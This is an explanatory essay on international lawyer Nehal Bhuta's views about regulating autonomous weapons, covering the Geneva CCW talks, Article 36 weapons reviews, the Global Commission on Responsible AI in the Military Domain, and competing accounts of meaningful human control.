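# Nehal Bhuta on Meaningful Human Control and the Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons

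## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the Geneva talks

Nehal Bhuta, professor of public international law at the University of Edinburgh, has written and spoken about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. Since 2014 states have met in Geneva, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons, to discuss whether these weapons need rules of their own. On that question, Bhuta holds that the law of war already supplies the rules of conduct, and that states must commit to making those rules effective when they design, test and use the weapons. He thinks a ban would not work.

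### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes the common understanding in nearly the same words, but adds that no definition is generally accepted.

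Read literally, the definition covers some old weapons. In 1943 Allied aircraft began dropping the Mark 24, an anti-submarine torpedo that the Allies called a mine to hide its capabilities. The aircrew chose the area of sea but had no control over the torpedo after release. It circled for about ten minutes, listening for a submarine, and steered towards the noise if it picked one up, so its acoustic sensors determined what it hit.

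In a recent case from Ukraine, officials at the drone maker Saker said one of its drones had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted in February 2024 that nobody had independently verified the claim, but that the technology to build such a weapon certainly existed.

Participants in the Geneva talks have disagreed from the start about whether the talks cover weapons like these. Diplomats there use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and in 2016 most delegations agreed that no such systems yet existed. The political scientist Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who took part in that year's meeting and is sceptical of a ban, described the dispute in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016). France wanted the term to cover only mobile systems that adapt to their surroundings, choose a target and fire with no link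 to the chain of command. Under that definition, the Mark 24 is merely automatic, and a drone with a human supervisor is also excluded. Pakistan objected to the premise that the weapons did not yet exist, and a group of campaigning scientists said that several states were already developing them.

In the chapter *Autonomy and uncertainty* (2016), Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos, then a doctoral researcher, reviewed the definitions in use at one of the Geneva meetings. They found that military experts, computer scientists and lawyers meant substantially different things by autonomy, and they linked the disagreement to the positions that states were taking on a possible ban. A state that defines autonomous weapons narrowly enough can support a ban without giving anything up.

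### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict whatever the weapon. Three of its rules come up constantly in this debate.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at military targets, never at civilians. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is therefore unlawful, whoever uses it. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Destroying an ammunition depot may justify some risk to the houses beside it, for example, but killing a single sentry does not justify levelling the street. Because the harm and the advantage are both forecasts, the law judges the attacker on what was foreseeable before the attack. To put these two rules into practice, attackers must also take precautions, which means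 doing what is feasible to verify the target and choosing a time and means of attack that reduce civilian harm.

Commanders apply most of these rules in the field, case by case, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and interprets IHL, observes in its 2006 guide to reviewing new weapons. Autonomy makes this difficult because whoever activates the weapon has to make the judgement before it has found its target, and the street may have filled with people in the meantime. At the 2016 meeting, France answered that the commander still weighs the likely presence of civilians, the expected advantage and the weapon's limits when deciding where and when to deploy it. How well this resolves the difficulty depends on how long the weapon operates and over what ground.

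Delegations also argued about the standard a machine would have to meet. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, told the 2014 meeting that a system must recognise the wounded "not like God would do, but like a human being would". Jeangène Vilmer thought this was the right comparison, but he considered the wider argument deadlocked because neither side could prove anything about weapons that did not exist.

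Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon or a new way of fighting would break the Protocol, or any other international rule binding on that state, "in some or all circumstances". The duty to carry out this check, which lawyers call a weapons review, applies as soon as a state begins to study or develop the weapon or method, and also when the state acquires or adopts one.

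On the ICRC's reading, a weapons review covers the weapon and the doctrine and rules of engagement that go with it. The review applies to off-the-shelf purchases and to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. The rule on modifications matters for autonomous weapons because the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may lie entirely in the software, so an update could call for a fresh review. Reviewers need to consider only the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They can approve it with conditions, which the armed forces should then write into their operating procedures.

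Article 36 binds the states that are party to the Protocol. The ICRC argues that the duty to review extends to every state, because a state that may not use illegal weapons needs some way of knowing which ones are illegal, but in its guide it says only that this is "arguably" so. The United States, Israel and India are outside the Protocol, but the first two have review procedures and were among eleven states that shared theirs with the Geneva meeting in 2016.

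The article's weak point is that it prescribes no review procedure. Each state designs its own review and need not publish the results, and when the ICRC wrote its guide, only a limited number of states were known to have any review mechanism. Bhuta emphasizes what states do before they use a weapon, so his approach depends heavily on this provision.

### From the 2013 mandate to the 2019 principles

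The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2013 its member states told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running record of the process. Three such meetings followed. France initiated and chaired the first, in May 2014, and Germany chaired the next two, in April 2015 and April 2016. Attendance grew from 87 states to 95.

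The phrase "meaningful human control", which came to dominate the discussion, is slightly older than the mandate. In April 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 published *Killer Robots* (2013), which called for an obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the group with coining the term. The group is named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, which invites confusion because that article leaves each state to examine its own weapons, while the group wants a new international rule. In a briefing for the third expert meeting, Article 36 (2016) argued that national reviews were not enough to deal with autonomous weapons.

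The campaigners proposed "meaningful human control" as the focus of discussion at the first expert meeting. In *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, Article 36 explained that the phrase had a tactical merit because every state has a stake in how people control weapons, whereas only a few may ever own the most advanced machines. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for human control over individual attacks. The chair's draft report noted that many speakers found the notion potentially useful and that others wanted further study. There has been disagreement since then about what the phrase requires in practice.

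In December 2016 the CCW's five-yearly review conference replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all member states. The UN's *Final report* (2017) on the following year's meeting of states records that the group was to meet for ten days in 2017. The group held one five-day session, in November. In its first report, the group affirmed that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems and that states remain responsible for deploying them. It drew up possible guiding principles in 2018 and added one more in 2019, on the interaction between people and machines. The CCW's member states endorsed the resulting eleven principles that year. After the 2022 session, the international relations blog Duck of Minerva still described them as the only international agreement on the subject.

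The principles are close to Bhuta's position. Under them, IHL continues to apply, people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and states should build risk assessment into design, development, testing and deployment. But the principles create no new legal duty and left open what should come next. In 2018 the group considered four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or no further legal measures. Digital Watch reports that the group listed the same four in 2019 without choosing among them.

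The decision rule explains much of this. The CCW works by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. A government that dislikes a text can withhold agreement until the others weaken it or time runs out, even if a large majority supports the text.

The recommendations of April 2016 are a mild example. France thought "meaningful human control" vague, and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The German chair proposed the neutral phrase "appropriate human involvement", and the text that all sides accepted said only that the matter was of critical importance and deserved further consideration. The talks can also fail outright. The group's next round of work ended in April 2021 with no agreed report on substance, only a summary in the chair's name. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that in November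 2026 the convention's 128 states parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The Guardian attributed the failure to Russia, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

Critics regard this as deliberate. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, accuses the states that build these weapons of using the consensus rule for over a decade to block negotiations that might restrain them. Supporters of a ban saw the problem early. In 2016 Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states asked to change a draft's description of the CCW from "the appropriate forum" to "an appropriate forum", which left open the possibility of negotiating elsewhere. The rule does have an advantage, since it keeps the major military powers in the talks, and a treaty they had no part in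 would not bind them.

### Bhuta's part

Bhuta was a commentator on the talks. The European University Institute in Florence, where he then taught, hosted a research workshop on 24 and 25 April 2014, less than three weeks before the first expert meeting. The workshop grew into the book *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2016. Bhuta is the first named of its five editors. He wrote one chapter with Pantazopoulos and the conclusion with two fellow editors, Susanne Beck and Robin Geiß.

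Several contributors to the book did address the Geneva meetings. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey spoke in 2014. The 2016 programme from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2016) lists the lawyer Neha Jain in the session on IHL, and the office's list of presenters includes Eliav Lieblich and Lucy Suchman. Lieblich's chapter, written with Eyal Benvenisti, argues that autonomous weapons are unlawful, while Geoffrey Corn's treats them as inevitable and considers how to manage them, so the volume doesn't show what Bhuta himself thinks.

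Bhuta took the book to Geneva on 1 March 2017 for the Geneva Academy's public panel *Autonomous Weapon Systems: Ban or Regulate?* (2017). Sassòli and Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR were also on the panel. By December 2018 he had moved to Edinburgh, and that month he lectured at the NATO Defence College in Rome to academics, officials and military officers from NATO countries. His paper was titled "Autonomy and Uncertainty: The Risks of Riskless Warfare" (Edinburgh Law School, *Professor Nehal Bhuta gives a lecture at the NATO Defence College*, 2018).

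The Dutch foreign ministry later invited Bhuta to join the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) as a commissioner. The Dutch government launched the commission at a summit in The Hague in 2023, according to HCSS, the Hague research centre that served as its secretariat. In Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta joins the Netherlands’ Global Commission on Responsible AI* (2024), he called the existing legal norms on force, hostilities and human rights "indispensable frameworks" for military AI, and acknowledged that the technology might pose new challenges to the law itself.

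Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the Commission. Its final report, *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), names 17 other commissioners, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a brigadier general from Singapore's defence ministry. HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* lists their affiliations, none of which is Russian. Bhuta was one of three international lawyers among them (Edinburgh Law School, 2025). In March 2025 he convened a two-day workshop in Edinburgh, supported by the British foreign ministry, where members of the Commission's 31-person expert group discussed drafts of twenty policy notes.

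The report, published in September 2025, centres on "responsibility by design", the idea that developers and armed forces should build in legal and ethical compliance from the earliest stage of a system's life. This is consistent with Bhuta's earlier work, but the chair and commissioners are jointly responsible for the text, so its recommendations are evidence of what he was prepared to agree on with 17 other people.

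## Bhuta's case for applying existing law before a weapon is used

Bhuta's approach grew out of an objection to how autonomous weapons were being defined. In the summary of their 2016 chapter, Bhuta and Pantazopoulos describe an ideal weapon that finds, tracks and fires on a target without human intervention while complying with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. They call this "a fantastic ideal type" and object to using it as the definition.

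If an autonomous weapon obeys IHL by definition, there is no point in asking whether it does. The only question left is whether it offends human dignity for a machine to kill people, even lawfully, and Bhuta and Pantazopoulos expected states, ethicists and lawyers to disagree reasonably about that. The definition also turns almost every question of legality into a question about what the technology can do. Suppose a manufacturer says that its drone can tell army lorries from delivery lorries. A lawyer who adopts the definition can reply only, "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then …", and has nothing to say about how the manufacturer tested the drone or who decided that the results were good enough.

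The two authors first ask whether international law prescribes any standards or processes for designing, testing, verifying and authorising these weapons. They thought lawyers urgently needed to study this and that the work might uncover deeper legal problems. The summary does not answer the question, so it does not show whether Bhuta already believed in 2016 that existing law was sufficient.

The ideal weapon, one that never breaks the law, is useful in moral philosophy because it isolates objections that don't depend on a weapon's mistakes. Even the most thorough testing would not answer those objections. But the real machines that armies buy do make mistakes, so a lawyer advising on a purchase needs to know how the machine fails and who has checked this.

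### What Bhuta said in 2025

Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta discusses the use of AI in warfare* (2025) quotes his interview that May on ABC Radio National, the Australian public broadcaster. Bhuta said that the substance of the rules on hostilities did not need replacing, but that "some form of commitment by states" was "desperately needed" on "how they are going to make these rules effective" when they create and use such systems.

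A rule of conduct is different from the means of keeping it. Proportionality, for example, is a rule of conduct, while a promise to withhold a weapon until it passes tests of how well it estimates civilian harm would be a way to make that rule effective. Bhuta saw a role for international law in securing such promises. According to Edinburgh Law School, he also said that a formal treaty could help determine who is responsible when an AI-enabled system violates IHL. His remark about rules is therefore not an argument against a new treaty.

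He was more specific about the dangers in an interview for *Nature* that October. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, quotes him asking whether a system might generate too many false positives when identifying targets, or might treat large numbers of civilian deaths as acceptable when targeting one suspected enemy soldier. Bhuta said that nobody really knows yet because the technology is immature.

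He also worried that armed forces would have an incentive to collect data more intrusively, because an effective system needs masses of it, including biometric information, voice calls, e-mails and records of people's movements. The rules on attacks offer little help, since the intrusion comes before any attack and may affect people who are never near one. His ABC remark concerned only the conduct of hostilities, so it is compatible with this worry, but a commitment confined to the targeting rules would not address the problem.

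Bhuta said that if a weapon system had a systematic bias in how it acquires targets, responsibility would lie somewhere between the developer and the military officials who authorised its use. He feared that accountability could become so diffuse that nobody could identify the people responsible for a violation, a problem he considers common to complex modern technologies. He therefore proposed regulating both the development and the use of these weapons.

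Better records would solve part of this problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a software architecture that records who authorised an engagement and under which instrument, and blocks any engagement outside the mission plan. The log would identify the officer who approved a strike, but it would not settle how much of the blame belongs to a developer whose training data made the system biased. Under the proposal, a weapon with this architecture would still need a legal review.

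Bhuta has also discussed the design stage on a technology podcast hosted by Zena Assaad, who sat on the Global Commission's expert group. According to Assaad's notes for the episode, *Navigating the legal landscape of AI in warfare with Nehal Bhuta*, both stressed the importance of building legality into the technology's design.

### What a weapons review can contribute

Bhuta does not mention weapons reviews in the *Nature* interview, and in his ABC remark he does not specify what form the commitment should take. Weapons reviews are still an obvious place to start, because Additional Protocol I already requires its states parties to conduct them.

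Some governments rely heavily on legal review of weapons. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) records that Australia submitted a paper on its review process to the Group of Governmental Experts as part of its case that existing IHL is sufficient. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but regards the duty to review as customary law, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020). The American directive described in that paper requires a legal review, rigorous hardware and software checks, and realistic operational tests before an autonomous weapon is fielded. A reviewer who finds a fault can list the corrections the weapon needs to pass next time, or ask for particular training or rules of engagement.

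However, the strength of a national procedure depends on the government that applies it. Bhuta told Fleming that the American framework used to be relatively risk-averse, but that the current administration rejects what it sees as unnecessary constraints on developing lethal capabilities.

The campaign group Article 36 gave the most detailed account of what reviewers should examine, in a discussion paper for the Geneva session of November 2017. It said reviewers should consider whether the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent enough, and examine the weapon's "target profile", the data the system treats as the sign of a target. They should establish which civilian objects or people might also fit the profile, and how reliably it works in different surroundings. They should also ask whether a commander can limit the area and duration of the operation tightly enough to foresee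 where the weapon will apply force, and whether anyone can deactivate it once it is active. A weapon with a broad target profile may need tighter limits on where and for how long it operates.

Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency gave the engineering reason for this attention to surroundings at a Geneva side event. He said that an autonomous system works only within its "design space", the conditions its makers had in mind, and soon becomes unpredictable outside it (Digital Watch, *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, 2018).

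### An illustration: one recogniser in two places

A system that performs exactly as its makers promised can still be acceptable in one place and dangerous in another. An example with invented figures illustrates Bhuta's worry about false positives. A recognition system detects 95% of military objects and wrongly flags 5% of civilian objects as military. An army uses it in two areas, each containing 1,000 objects.

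| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects | 500 | 20 |
| Civilian objects | 500 | 980 |
| Military objects flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Civilian objects flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 5% | 72% |

The recogniser is the same in both areas and classifies 95% of objects correctly in each. But area B has so many civilian objects that a 5% false-positive rate produces more wrong flags than there are military objects. The engineers would have to cut that rate to about 0.1% to bring the share of flags that are wrong in area B down to 5%.

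The example favours the machine by assuming that its error rates are the same everywhere, when a recogniser trained on armoured columns in open country might do worse in a town. However, a flag need not lead to an attack if a person has the time and information to check it.

The law sets no minimum accuracy rate for verifying targets. According to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), the standard is what a reasonable commander would do with the information available at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons demand more than the rule of distinction requires. That argument has some merit in area A, since soldiers also misidentify targets. It is much weaker in area B, where a commander who knew the figures would expect about seven in ten flags to be wrong.

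A general certificate that the recogniser can distinguish civilian from military objects would be of little use to that commander. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), on machine learning in anti-drone defences, warns that requiring such proof gives a false sense of complying with IHL, because there is always a probability of error. A useful review would therefore state the conditions of its approval: the kind of area, the expected share of military objects, the length of the mission and whether a person must confirm each target.

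### Where reviews fall short

The first difficulty is that some states are outside the Protocol, and many of those inside it have done little about reviews. Digital Watch reported that Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, said at the 2018 side event that few states had ever developed a review protocol. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), Regan and Davidovic make a moral argument that reaches further than the treaty but isn't legally binding. They accept that states may invest in AI-enabled weapons to protect their people, but hold that justice in preparing for war requires rigorous testing before deployment.

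Secrecy also weakens the system. States need not publish their reviews, so other governments can't easily check whether a state has kept a promise to test its weapons rigorously. This is a serious problem for Bhuta's proposal, which depends on states trusting one another's commitments.

Reviews also typically take place towards the end of the acquisition process, when there is little room to revise the design, according to *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), a case study from Australia. The study recommends starting them in early design and development, the stage that Bhuta and Pantazopoulos wanted lawyers to examine.

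A weapon may also change after reviewers approve it. Software updates can call for a fresh review, and so can a new link between existing machines. Article 36 gives the example of an army reconfiguring an armed drone to take its targeting instructions from a separate computer. Machine learning makes the problem worse because the way the system analyses data may itself be unstable.

Testers are also struggling with related software outside weapons. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that established and newer test methods both rely on assumptions about a system's behaviour that hold less well for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, because of how they are designed. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched a network of these agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised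 to test it rigorously.

These criticisms of reviews come from other people, but one of Bhuta's own arguments suggests a similar problem. He told Fleming that changes in the technology might quickly make a ban ineffective. The same changes could make a one-off review out of date.

Even so, strengthening reviews may be the most practical step. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) ranks this as the easiest of the measures it considers, ahead of changing how operators think about their weapons.

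### The Global Commission's answer

GC REAIM addresses several of these gaps. Bhuta was one of eight commissioners who led or co-led its workstreams, but he was not on the five-member drafting committee, so the wording should not be credited to him.

The Commission describes due diligence, a state's duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, as one of several existing obligations. In the Commission's account, this duty requires states to work at meeting the rules of conduct, including by testing the performance, reliability and legal compliance of their systems. It does not change the rules themselves. What counts as sufficient effort changes as risks change and experts learn more. Bhuta took a similar position on ABC radio, but he asked states for a commitment, whereas the Commission says that they already have an obligation. If the Commission is right, a new agreement would mainly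 spell out what the existing duty requires.

The recommendations cover a system's whole life. During planning, developers should identify the applicable law and work with legal experts to plan how the system will comply with it. States should invest enough in testing to give decision-makers as much confidence in an AI system as in a comparable system without AI. After deployment, monitoring and legal audits should continue, partly because the law itself may change. Systems that learn from their actions in the field need more frequent testing, with a repeatable procedure and further checks after significant updates.

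To stop responsibility from becoming diffuse, GC REAIM wants armed forces and developers to map who is responsible for what at each stage. It also wants them to keep audit trails of training data, software patches, system outputs and the points where people intervened. If a biased system attacked the wrong targets, investigators could then trace the fault to the data, a later patch or the decision to deploy.

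The Commission accepts that Article 36 reviews alone may be insufficient because private companies now develop so much military technology. It suggests that states use procurement contracts to make companies show early how they have reduced the risks. It also asks states to publish their national strategies and testing standards, so that outsiders could see which standards a government applies, though not necessarily how a particular weapon performed against them.

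None of this advice is binding on states. The Commission concedes that legal considerations in design cannot by themselves guarantee accuracy in operation, and it found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm.

### How much risk is too much?

A state could follow all these recommendations and still not know when a weapon was safe enough to use. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues cite the 2016 chapter as an example of a growing tendency to treat regulating these weapons as risk management. They favour the approach but object that there is no shared framework for assessing the risks. Without one, two governments could test similar weapons in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

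They adapt a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The assessor first considers four things:

- the hazard, such as the weapon's autonomy, payload and range;
- the exposure, meaning the people and objects within its reach;
- their vulnerability, for example civilians who cannot leave the area;
- the response, meaning safeguards such as remote deactivation or limits on where the weapon can operate.

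The assessor then rates the risk of each possible harm as negligible, low, high or extreme, using a matrix with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. The rating also depends on the quality of the evidence. A targeting error that looks unlikely on weak evidence may deserve the same rating as a more likely event that assessors understand well.

The last step is to decide how much risk is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy to compare how badly the weapon would interfere with a principle such as distinction with how important the military benefit is. The higher the ratio of interference to benefit, the stronger the case for protecting the principle. They assign no numbers because states have not agreed on acceptable levels of risk and any figures might look arbitrary.

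The matrix is provisional, and sharing it would help only if states also agreed on which likelihood to measure. In the version that Blanchard and colleagues print, a serious harm with a likelihood below 20% counts as negligible. For the recogniser in the illustration, an assessor who entered the 5% chance that it flags a given civilian object would call the risk negligible in both areas. An assessor who entered the 72% chance that a given flag in area B is wrong would call the risk there extreme.

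They would also have to agree on who decides. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of states, armed forces, humanitarian organisations and civilians to set the thresholds, but admit it is hard to say who belongs to a global community for this purpose. They also doubt that Article 36 is currently suitable for checking compliance, since it gives little guidance on how to conduct a review.

### Reviews in the draft text

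In Geneva, commitments of this kind belong in the "rolling text", the chair's evolving draft of elements for an instrument on autonomous weapons. The May 2025 version, as GC REAIM quotes it, closely follows Article 36 of the Protocol in asking states to conduct legal reviews.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) objects that the draft places too much confidence in current testing and oversight methods, because the systems can evolve beyond what those methods cover. This is a reason to retest systems frequently and to refuse approval when testers cannot predict how a system will change.

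Human Rights Watch raised a different objection in January 2026. The part of the draft on reviews and on preventing harm across a weapon's life opened with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". The organisation wanted the phrase deleted because weapons reviews are already a legal obligation for many states. If the phrase stayed, a government could argue that testing and review were not legally required. Human Rights Watch also said these provisions should not carry less weight than the rest of the text, especially if the text became a binding treaty.

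Human Rights Watch also asked for a deleted passage to be restored, under which states would ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The passage would have given reviewers in every participating state the same four qualities to test for, though it set no numerical threshold.

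## Whether meaningful human control should be a legal standard

Weapons reviews mostly take place before anyone uses the weapon. Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use itself. It would require people to keep a substantive, not merely formal, role in the use of force. Lawyers disagree about what this requires and whether it should be a legal duty.

In his recorded statements, Bhuta neither endorses nor rejects meaningful human control as a treaty standard. He came closest to taking a position in the *Nature* interview, where he told Fleming that the risks of escalation and unintended conflict could be high if states take approaches that "do not ensure human judgement and lawfulness". He did not specify whose judgement he meant, or whether that person must exercise it during the attack or could do so earlier. He also thought some states would probably deploy weapons capable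 of making decisions to kill, and said the question was whether countries wished to regulate them.

The subject came up again at the workshop he convened in March 2025. Edinburgh Law School lists "the challenge of ensuring meaningful human control" among the workshop's themes, alongside automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough questioning. The list is evidence of what the experts discussed, not of Bhuta's opinion. In the remark the law school quotes, he only thanks the sponsor and predicts that the discussions will have a lasting impact.

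Bhuta, Beck and Geiß took a more philosophical approach in *Present futures* (2016), the concluding chapter of their book. They write in the chapter's summary that arguing about the future of machines also means arguing about what, if anything, is distinctively human about an activity. They cite the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw violence as a means that technology can improve but that always serves something human. The summary does not propose a legal test.

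### The Global Commission on control and responsibility

The commissioners of GC REAIM, including Bhuta, agreed on three guiding principles, one of which is that engineers must design military AI so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". But a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can recall, so responsibility does not guarantee control. Of the Commission's five core recommendations, only the one on nuclear weapons calls for human control "at a legally binding level". Even for nuclear weapons, the Commission would accept national policy declarations instead of an international agreement.

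For other weapons, the Commission thinks the amount of oversight should depend on the task. It notes that some older weapons already operate with little or no human oversight. In GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which commissioner Thompson Chengeta first drafted for the UN Secretary-General in 2025, the Commission called for "context-appropriate human judgement". It reasoned that autonomy by definition reduces or removes the human role, so keeping people responsible may mean focusing on the decisions they make earlier in a system's life.

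The Commission also addresses the moment of attack, warning that fast and complex systems could turn people into "mere rubber stampers". It holds that people can be accountable for a decision only if they understand the facts, the moral considerations and the likely consequences. A state remains legally responsible when an autonomous system carries out the state's decision. But convicting an individual of a war crime still requires proof of that person's state of mind, which may be hard to establish if an operator approved a strike without understanding why the system proposed it.

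### Control as a separate legal duty

The campaign group Article 36 wants a duty of meaningful human control over every individual attack. Boillot (2014) spoke for the group at a Geneva side event. In *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, she argued that existing law implies human control but does not explicitly require it. She feared that increasingly autonomous weapons would erode the control that people now take for granted.

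In her account, control begins with the ability to predict the outcome of an attack. The people in charge need information about the military objective, the civilians nearby, how the weapon finds and strikes its target, and what its effects will be. They must then weigh this information morally and legally and decide whether to attack. Boillot warned that having a person "in" or "on" the loop does not guarantee any of this.

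A later model of meaningful human control, developed by legal scholars, assigns three duties to the people who operate a weapon. They must act as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunctioning weapon before it attacks civilians or causes excessive harm. They must be involved closely enough for a court to hold them criminally responsible if the weapon's use breaks the law. They must also make life-and-death decisions themselves, because a machine is not a moral agent and leaving such decisions to it would offend human dignity.

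The model then ranks control on a five-level scale, adapted from one by Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks the target while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks the target with no further human involvement.

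The top two levels are the default, and states could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Level 4 might be enough for Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming missiles. It would not be enough for the Harpy NG, an Israeli drone that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, because the enemy may move a radar next to a school in the meantime. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the time and area were so limited that people had, in effect, already chosen the target.

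### Control as whatever existing law requires

Tim McFarland's *Autonomous weapons and human control* appeared in 2018 on the ICRC's blog, which does not speak for the organisation. It starts from the fact that people write the software. On this view, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon relies on a decision process that people defined earlier, instead of deciding in the moment, and does not hand the decision to a machine. The decision may become broader, more like setting a policy than picking a target, but humans still make it.

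The law therefore applies as it does to any other weapon. Attackers must still take precautions, which include calling off an attack if circumstances change. They may sometimes be able to do this through an autonomous weapon, but at other times they will need to be directly involved. Meaningful human control, in the post's sense, means taking whatever human or technical measures are necessary to keep the operation within the law and the commander's intent.

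A reader of the post objected that programmers cannot control what a machine learns later. The author replied that developers would have to limit what it could learn, but left open whether each significant new behaviour would need its own legal review. The author also accepted that concerns about dignity might justify a separate requirement, beyond control, for a minimum level of human involvement.

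In their chapter in Bhuta's 2016 volume, Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti also start from existing law, but conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful. They argue that a state using force must exercise discretion in each case, and that an autonomous weapon cannot meet this obligation because its programmers have bound that discretion in advance. According to the blog post, a decision made in advance can satisfy the law, but Lieblich and Benvenisti think someone must still be deciding at the time of the attack.

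### Control as the wrong test

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects the standard because he thinks people are bad at meeting it. He takes as typical the conditions proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an expert campaign group, which require a person to be fully aware of the target area, have enough time to deliberate about the target, and be able to abort the attack quickly. He argues that people under the pressure of combat cannot reliably do these things, and that faster weapons and swarms will eventually make control impossible.

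Heller prefers "meaningful human certification", an idea from the engineer Missy Cummings, who later served on the Global Commission with Bhuta. Before activating a weapon, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. He expects them to make better decisions because they would be away from the fighting and have time to think. But a commander who relies on a certificate may not know that a crowd has gathered since the weapon took off.

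Arthur Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, supports human control but thinks the word "meaningful" has delayed the Geneva talks. Some people take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier. He also finds the term too passive, because an operator could satisfy it with a kill switch that nobody ever touches.

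Holland Michel proposes "mindful human control", under which the operator must be present, undistracted and aware of their own biases, tiredness and stress. This is a better description of good control than the requirement of a kill switch. He calls it a measurable standard, but he does not explain how an investigator could establish afterwards whether an operator was paying attention.

### Does the standard add anything to IHL?

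If existing law already implies human control, as Boillot said, a treaty requiring it would partly restate duties attackers already have. IHL forbids using a weapon without a person's help if it needs that help to tell civilians from soldiers. An explicit rule might still be useful here, because states would not have to argue about whether a particular weapon was good enough to work alone.

The standard adds a new duty only where a weapon could comply with IHL without human help. Suppose an autonomous weapon can reliably recognise enemy warships, and a commander sends it into a stretch of sea with no civilian vessels. IHL might well permit this even if the weapon selected which ship to attack and when, but a duty to control every individual attack could forbid it. Supporters of that duty therefore need a reason for it other than better compliance with IHL.

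In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons may follow the rules better than people do. They still object to such weapons because the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier can let an enemy go, whereas an autonomous weapon would systematically use as much force as the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to hold back as essential to human dignity and to humanity in war.

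They acknowledge that the duty would be new and "potentially revolutionary". They find some support for it in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law. IHL usually takes priority in wartime because it is more specific, but they argue that human rights law might take priority here because the drafters of IHL did not foresee the problem.

Heller had already answered a version of this argument based on compassion. He discusses an incident at Anzio in the Second World War, when British soldiers spotted a German soldier enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. In Heller's view, sparing him was an ethical choice that the law did not require, and it may have led to other deaths later.

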